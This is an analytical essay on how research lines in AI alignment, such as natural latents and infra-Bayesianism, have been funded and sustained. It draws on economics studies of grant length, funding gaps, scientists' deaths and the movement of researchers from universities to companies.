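Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 600 heads, an observer who doesn't know the bias has good reason to expect about 600 in the second. An observer who already knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition. It also nearly meets the redundancy condition, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error).

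Suppose Alice explains the flips by the bias and Bob explains them by some other latent. They make the same predictions, and Bob's latent also makes the two batches independent. Bob's latent must then contain all the information the batches share. That includes the bias, since Alice can work it out from either batch. Alice's concept can therefore be translated into Bob's way of thinking, however strange it is.

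Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, because anyone who has that record can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can work hers out from the first batch alone. Bob could equally use the second batch, so Alice must be able to work out her latent from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

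The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol notes which side of the coin came up more often in each batch. If every bias was equally likely at the start, seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, for which either side could come up more often.

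Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth himself pointed out in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that very small changes to those predictions can break the result.

### Where natural abstractions stand

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants for work on the long-term future, was Wentworth's main early funder. The LTFF's *May 2021* (2021) report lists a $35,000 grant to him to test the hypothesis, and four of the fund's six managers gave the proposal the highest possible score. At $90,000 a year, that grant would last less than five months. The LTFF's *December 2021* (2021) report lists another $50,000, which the fund recommended to a private donor. The 2025 paper acknowledges both the LTFF and the Survival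 and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn donates.

Wentworth and David Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents. They wrote a first paper for the Iliad conference proceedings and called it "mediocre" in the post that introduced *Natural Latents*. That first paper used a weaker kind of latent, and every result needed a confusing caveat. They later proved that the cleaner kind exists wherever the weaker kind does, and rewrote the paper.

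Their focus had moved by the time of Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025), which describes natural latents as a first step toward a theory of abstraction. They don't know what the next step will look like. The existing mathematics describes which information matters at a distance, such as the energy of a gas, but not how a mind should represent that information or what laws connect the quantities. They also want to learn how training builds the structure of the world into a neural network, and think they will probably need singular learning theory or something like it. One reader objected that the theory in its basic form describes a learner that considers every possible solution at once, whereas real training moves step by step and may never reach a solution that needs many parts in place together.

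Another reader doubted the plan itself, arguing that energy may be a natural concept for any mind, but love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might have no equivalent. This is a serious objection because Wentworth hopes to locate human values. The theorem doesn't resolve it, because it applies only where two agents already make the same predictions about the same observations.

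Outsiders have reviewed this line of research more than they have extended it. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed its claims and theorems at length in 2023. Nate Soares of MIRI also reviewed it, and liked Wentworth's intuitions and ambition but found the technical ideas oversold. Both reviews came before the 2025 theorem. Arb Research lists Sam Eisenstat, Fernando Rosas and Paul Colognese alongside Wentworth and Lorell as working on theories of concepts, but work on the same broad question is weaker evidence that others are extending this line than a new result built on natural latents would be. Wentworth and Lorell named no institution on the paper and gave their LessWrong pages and personal email addresses as contacts.

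### Infra-Bayesianism and the agenda behind it

Kosoy first described the learning-theoretic agenda in 2018. She wanted a mathematical theory of agents that learn, good enough to prove that a method of aligning them works under stated assumptions. In her updated account, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she complained that people often confuse the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, its best-known part.

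Infra-Bayesianism deals with a problem that agent foundations researchers also faced, which is that the real world, which contains the agent, is too complicated to be one of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false can become confident in the wrong one. Kosoy presents the theory as a solution in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows. Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent knows nothing more. It picks the second machine because the lowest possible probability of a payout is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first.

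Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. According to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, their introduction appeared in August 2020, and the extension to "physicalism", which concerns agents that are part of the physical world, followed in November 2021. Kosoy released work on simple choice problems in May 2024 and a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in April 2025.

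This line of research now has a small organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), led by Kosoy. When CORAL consisted of her and Appel, Kosoy posted a request on the funding platform Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, for money to hire a third researcher. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The money came from the British government's research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, the LTFF, MIRI and the SFF, and the LTFF and MIRI had paid Kosoy directly. The Manifund request raised nothing. This is only one request on one platform, but it suggests that a founder who can raise money for her own work may still struggle to raise it for a newcomer.

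On LessWrong, Kosoy describes herself as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and says that her doctoral research and her work at CORAL are the same. She is also director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit. Grants to individuals have therefore paid for only part of her work, and a clean test of how long such grants sustain research would need a researcher with no other support.

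### A test by outsiders

For almost six years, infra-Bayesianism consisted mostly of definitions and theorems. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a series of introductory posts, made it easier to learn. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues then built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The team had 14 equal first authors and a mentor, at universities from Buenos Aires to Stuttgart, and none of them lists CORAL as an affiliation. They met through SPAR, a part-time programme that matches newcomers with mentors.

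To update correctly, the agent has to remember more than a Bayesian one does. It values a plan as

value = min (λ · E[reward] + b)

where the minimum is over all the members of its set. E[reward] is the expected reward under one distribution, and λ is the weight of that distribution. When an observation rules out some futures, a Bayesian agent forgets them. The infra-Bayesian agent adds what they would have been worth to b, so that the plan it judged best at the start still looks best afterwards.

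In the main experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. Bayesian agents started with an estimate of how likely the world was to be risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent made no estimate. Regret is the number of points by which an agent falls short of the best possible strategy.

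| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Rate of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong estimate and no better than one with a good estimate. When nearly every world was safe, its caution lost it many points. Each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 points of regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that machine about 99 times.

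The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the player will leave a second box alone. The agent left the second box alone whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make that worthwhile, which with Aryal and colleagues' payoffs meant a predictor that was right more than 55% of the time. But the agent was given the rules and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

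These are toy problems with a few outcomes and no lasting states, and Aryal and colleagues say scaling up is still an open problem. But outsiders learned a difficult theory from its published description and implemented it in working code. By that measure, the learning-theoretic agenda has spread further than natural abstractions, though both are still small.

### Three funding cliffs

In 2021, according to Wentworth, the LTFF complained that it had too few good projects to fund. Even more money became available in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund. By September, the fund had committed about $160 million, some of it to individuals. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

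Recipients might have to repay even money they had already spent, because creditors of the bankrupt FTX might want it back. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded, returned a $1.25 million grant. People on small grants had less to return but also fewer other resources. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* expresses satisfaction with what the money had made possible, but uncertainty about how FTX would affect future funding.

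By the summer of 2023, the LTFF was short of money, though it had been looking for applicants no more than two years earlier. It was also trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, one of its largest donors. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar that other people gave, up to $3.5 million, so other donors had to give $1.75 million for the fund to receive the full amount.

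The third funding cliff came in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to leave several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants and, by default, not to enter new ones. Good Ventures supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. Open Philanthropy apologised to the recipients and called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk. Moskovitz said that FTX's arrival had made him feel other large donors were coming, and that he started worrying about their absence again after FTX collapsed.

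Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, had earlier built Lightspeed Grants to help new donors give money away. He said he had largely stopped working on it because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider some of the work it had excluded, such as research on whether AI systems could have moral status. A researcher whose one-year grant ended in 2024 would have needed another income long before then.

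Neither research line stopped. Wentworth and Lorell worked on natural latents throughout 2023 and 2024, and Kosoy published every year from 2020 to 2025. Neither Wentworth nor Kosoy names FTX or Good Ventures as a funder of this work, so the first and third funding cliffs probably affected them mainly by sending more applicants to the LTFF and the SFF. Having several funders also helped, since Kosoy had five in one year and could have continued after losing one. But Wentworth and Kosoy both had strong reputations before the money ran short. People on their first grant were the most likely to have given up, and they are hard to count because they left few papers.

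### Small grants in late 2026

More money is now available than the two founders' budgets suggest, but much of it goes to organisations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports about $34 million for 89 organisations in that year's round, 86% of it for AI. An individual usually needs a charity to receive such a grant on their behalf. MIRI, for example, agreed to handle part of Eisenstat's award. Another source is the Alignment Project, which OpenAI describes as one of the largest funds for independent alignment research so far, but competition for its grants is strong.

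Researchers with no institution now compete with more experienced people than they did in 2021, including former MIRI staff, and with much larger organisations for attention. Resolution's $160 million grant would fund CORAL for 400 years at its reported spending. A well-known researcher can still live on several small grants at once, but the easy conditions Wentworth described in 2021, when one main fund had money to spare, ended in 2023.

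Small grants also do little to bring in successors. Kosoy asked in early 2025 who would be interested in a mentorship programme, and CORAL's third researcher would have needed training. Wentworth has tried to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Universities are still the main places that pay for that study.

### Whether the field rewards easy problems

To explain why so few people work on problems like his, Wentworth compares most alignment researchers, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

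Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate and soon has small results to show. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily measure whether they make anyone safer, so Bob stays in the field. After this happens enough times, most of the field works on whatever is easy. Wentworth also thinks that many people turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they see nowhere to start, and come up with reasons afterwards. He would recruit people with roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist and keep them somewhat apart from the existing field.

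One reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in the MATS training programme, and that in many fields a few people do good work even though most work is poor. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

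Debate is a poor example of an easy problem, because its researchers ran into obfuscated arguments in 2020 and kept working until they had a protocol that deals with many of them in 2026. Wentworth could answer that this still doesn't help to align a superintelligence, and no result so far settles that. His account of how people leave the field is more convincing, and it applies especially to the grants he recommends. A doctoral student has about five years of funding, while someone on a one-year grant has to persuade a funder again within months. Wentworth advises newcomers to publish their strategy and reasoning online before they apply, which at least gives a funder something to judge when work on a hard problem has not yet produced a result.

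## What studies of science show about funding, departures and continuity

Histories of seven research lines can't show how often a short grant or the loss of a leader ends a line. Economists have studied similar events across thousands of scientists, but none of the studies described here compares alignment research lines across universities, nonprofits, companies and independent grants. If half of the lines in one setting lasted five years and 70% of those in another did, a researcher would need about 93 lines from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Alignment research is probably too small and too young to have that many.

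Much of the evidence comes from the US life sciences, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, pays for most academic research and publishes data on its grants.

### Longer funding for people

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of succeeding and advised him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would end his funding. The NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

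Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether scientists take more risks when their funders allow it. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit that usually appoints scientists for five years, renews most appointments at least once and lets its investigators change projects. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. Recent results made a clear difference only at the second review, so investigators could recover from a bad start. Those who lost their appointment still received two more years of funding. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years and is hard to renew without results.

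The researchers compared 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. They left out 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the investigators', and looked at how each group's output changed.

Hughes funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. Their output stayed close to the comparison group's for about three years and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who checked after two years would have seen no benefit.

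The main weakness is selection, since the institute may be good at choosing people who are about to do their best work. The extra failures are some evidence against that explanation. The investigators also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

These results matter most for nonprofits and independent grants, where commitments are shortest. But all the Hughes investigators held university posts or similar positions, and nobody in the study lived on a grant alone, so it is better evidence for longer grants than for working without an employer. The study also compares five-year terms with only slightly shorter ones, so we can only guess at the effect of extending a one-year grant to five years.

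Longer funding did not keep scientists on the same subject. Azoulay and colleagues compared the keywords of papers from before the appointments with those from several years afterwards, and found that the overlap was about 10% lower for Hughes investigators than for prize winners. Scientists whose funding follows them are free to drop a research line as well as to continue it. Daniel Murfet, for example, was a tenured professor when he turned from algebraic geometry to singular learning theory.

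### What a short gap in funding does

NIH research grants usually last four or five years. Even when the agency renews one, the money can arrive late because Congress has not passed a budget or the scientist had to revise the application. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied grants that came up for renewal from 2005 to 2018 and were eventually renewed. More than 20% had a funding gap of over 30 days, and the median of those gaps was 88 days.

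The researchers linked university payments to tax and census records so they could follow students, postdocs and technicians as well as professors. They compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in similar laboratories that did not. About 4,200 people worked in laboratories with one main NIH grant, and about 13,500 in laboratories with several.

| People | Effect of a gap on the chance of having no job in the US |
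|---|---|
| Everyone in single-grant laboratories | Up 3 percentage points, or almost 40% |
| Doctoral students and postdocs in those laboratories | Up 6.1 points, or about 60% |
| Faculty in those laboratories | No effect found |
| Everyone in laboratories with several grants | No effect found |

The effect of a funding gap on single-grant laboratories lasted at least five years. About half of the additional people who had no US job after a gap seem to have left the country, and most published less than before. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than people whose funding had not stopped. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. One professor told the researchers that a technician had taken another job before the money arrived.

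Tham (2023) found that laboratories with a gap in funding cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the gap to a year after it. In the worst month, they cut it by more than 90%. Most of the savings came from payments to employees, and the cuts were smaller when the professor had other grants.

Tham and colleagues measured a mild form of interruption, because they left out grants that were never renewed, and only about a fifth of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Since 2025 the NIH has also ended some grants outright. The Analytical Scientist's *Federal Funding Uncertainty Leaves US Research in Limbo* reports that a University of Montana professor learned by email on 28 May 2025 that his grant had ended immediately. Tham and colleagues also followed people, so their study doesn't show whether the research lines continued. A professor who loses a postdoc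 can hire another, but the new one has to learn the work from the beginning.

The finding applies well to universities, and it qualifies the case for tenure. When funding lapses, the professor stays, but the people who might have carried the research line elsewhere drop out. A lapse probably does more harm to someone on an independent grant, who leads the research as a professor does but has no more job security than a postdoc. Abram Demski, for example, had no university salary to fall back on when he left MIRI.

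As far as the researchers could tell, having several grants protected the NIH laboratories completely. Vanessa Kosoy's five funders in one year gave her similar protection. Two NIH grants usually end at different times, so one can pay salaries while the other is late, but when FTX failed, all the Future Fund's grants were in doubt at once. Alignment funders also share donors. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. A researcher whose three grants all depend on one foundation's money is closer to the position of someone with a single grant.

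### After a leading scientist dies

Stuart Russell has co-written most of the main papers on assistance games, and Geoffrey Irving was central to debate for years. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to fields that lose such people, using the cases of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. An algorithm assigned papers to subfields by their words and keywords, so researchers in the same subfield did not need to know or cite one another.

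After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Outsiders already wrote most of the papers, so their smaller percentage change had the larger effect on the total. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators would typically write 11 and outsiders 89. After the death, collaborators would write about 9 and outsiders about 97, for a total of 105 or 106. The estimated overall increase of about 5% is too imprecise to rule out no change, but the two groups clearly moved in opposite directions. The same pattern appears when only sudden deaths, which nobody could have prepared for, are counted.

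When a scientist dies, collaborators seem to lose a source of ideas as well as a co-author. Earlier research found that output fell most among collaborators whose separate work was close to the dead scientist's. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites earlier studies that put the fall in collaborators' total output at only 5–8%. Output within the subfield fell much more, which suggests that many collaborators turned to other subjects, although the samples differ.

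The outsiders' additional papers addressed central questions in the subfield but drew on different literature. The number of their papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited some did not rise. The number among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

Few of the dead scientists had formal power over grants or journals, and fewer than 1% sat on an NIH review panel, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader on the leader's own subject. They also found suggestive evidence that fewer outsiders arrived where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled access to money and journals.

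A leader who keeps a research line going for decades can also keep out other approaches to the same question. MIRI's small, secretive agent foundations group may have benefited from staying together, but the life-science evidence suggests that close-knit groups also discourage people who would have approached the problem differently.

Growth in a subfield can also make it hard to see that a research line has been absorbed. After a leader dies, work on the question can grow even as the leader's methods fall out of use.

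The finding applies mainly to universities and poorly to the smallest alignment subjects. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics. The typical subfield they studied already had dozens of papers by people who had never worked with the leader. Natural abstractions, with two main researchers, has no comparable group of outsiders, so losing one of the two could end the work. Debate is in a better position because several groups with no visible link to Irving now publish on it. A researcher who changes employers can also still answer questions, defend old ideas and recruit, so a move is much less disruptive than a death.

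### Why companies withdraw from research

Large American companies used to run laboratories that made basic discoveries, including the transistor and the laser. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured how far these companies withdrew from science. They linked 452,297 scientific papers to 4,068 publicly traded US firms from 1980 to 2006. They followed individual firms over time because new firms that never published could by themselves lower the average.

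Newcomers accounted for much of the decline, but firms with established research programmes also cut back markedly. High-quality papers declined most. Research, as opposed to development, fell from 28% of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009, according to National Science Foundation figures that Arora and colleagues cite.

One reason may be that research became less profitable for the firms that paid for it, even though it remained useful. Over the same period, a company's scientific work came to add less to its stock price and takeover price, while its patents added as much as before. New inventions still relied on science as much as they had, and the science they used was no older. Companies could increasingly buy inventions from universities and start-ups, and rivals could profit from what they published. Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical user interface, for example, but Apple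 and Microsoft earned most of the rewards. Arora and colleagues discuss these explanations without testing which matters most.

The study's measure can miss research that a company continues but stops publishing. The researchers think a real withdrawal fits the evidence better, but they can't rule out that companies only stopped publishing. The same uncertainty would affect any count of alignment papers from Google DeepMind, which has delayed some publications for six months. The study also has no comparison group of universities, so it can't show that research lines last longer there.

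The trend is a poor guide to today's AI companies because the data end in 2006 and technology firms have since hired many researchers. The economic reasoning applies to them better. A company has little incentive to pay for safety results that every competitor can use, and more incentive to pay for work that helps it release its own models. Anthropic's decision to give more weight to interpretability research that could help within 18 months fits this pattern. So does OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire, since a company that can acquire a research group has less need to support one for ten years.

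### Who leaves universities for companies

AI companies were recruiting scientists while older industries were withdrawing from science. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki and colleagues, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to companies, especially from elite universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), by Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, found a similar shift among 150,000 computer scientists between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than it predicted an academic job.

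*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later paper with the same lead author as the 2021 study, used OpenAlex, an open database of publications. It found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* quotes an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. By that estimate, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The younger group's actual chance of moving may still be small. For example, it would be 1% a year if 0.01% of the veterans moved each year.

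Universities thus tend to lose people just as they could start their own research groups. A departing professor may also take students along. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* traces the beginning of the shift to industry to an academic who sold a start-up to Google and moved there with two graduate students. Such departures threaten work on assistance games more than a late grant does, because it will eventually need a successor to Russell and half of the former CHAI students with listed posts went to companies.

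*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers' papers tend to be less novel and have less impact after they move to companies. The move may not be the cause, because researchers who attract job offers have often just had unusual success, and their next papers would probably do less well wherever they worked. Companies may also keep their employees' most valuable results private. A convincing test would compare people who accepted a company's offer with similar people who declined one.

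The studies of AI researchers are the most relevant of this evidence to alignment, because the same companies recruit from the same doctoral programmes. But they track people, not research lines, and a line can move with its researchers, as mechanistic interpretability did with Chris Olah. The studies also classify employers only as universities or industry, so they provide almost no information about nonprofits or independent grants.

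### How AI researchers change topics and habits

Researchers can also abandon a line without changing jobs. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked 3.7 million computer scientists from 1990 to 2025. For each year in which a researcher published, they recorded whether most of that researcher's papers were about AI, computer systems or theory. They counted 918,862 changes of category, about one for every four researchers, and 54% of them were moves into AI. Mid-career researchers with a moderately strong record were the most likely to move into AI.

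Some of this is expected because AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025. However, AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of the study, while theory steadily lost them. The method can also misclassify a single unusual paper as a change of subject when a researcher publishes only once or twice a year.

The categories are too broad to measure how often alignment researchers switch research lines. Someone who left interpretability for debate might still be counted under "AI", and a theorist who began applying the same mathematics to neural networks could be counted as having moved. The decline of theory still matters to university work on debate and agent foundations, which needs people trained in theory. It could help that work in the short run by sending mathematicians towards alignment, but hurt it later if fewer students learn the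 mathematics.

AI subfields may also differ widely from the average for the whole field. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024 in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They found that collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning, while research on the web and information retrieval remained strongly driven by industry. Alignment is much smaller than either and has its own funders, so there is little reason to expect it to match the average.

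*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers that had code attached and found that academic and company teams still worked very differently. Mixed teams chose questions and handled code more like company teams, and both their papers and their code were more successful. Collaboration may not be the cause of that success, because companies may choose to work with the strongest academics.

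For a university research line, the difference in questions may matter more than the difference in success. Researchers who need a company's models or computing power can keep their posts and students while their work shifts towards what the company wants to know.
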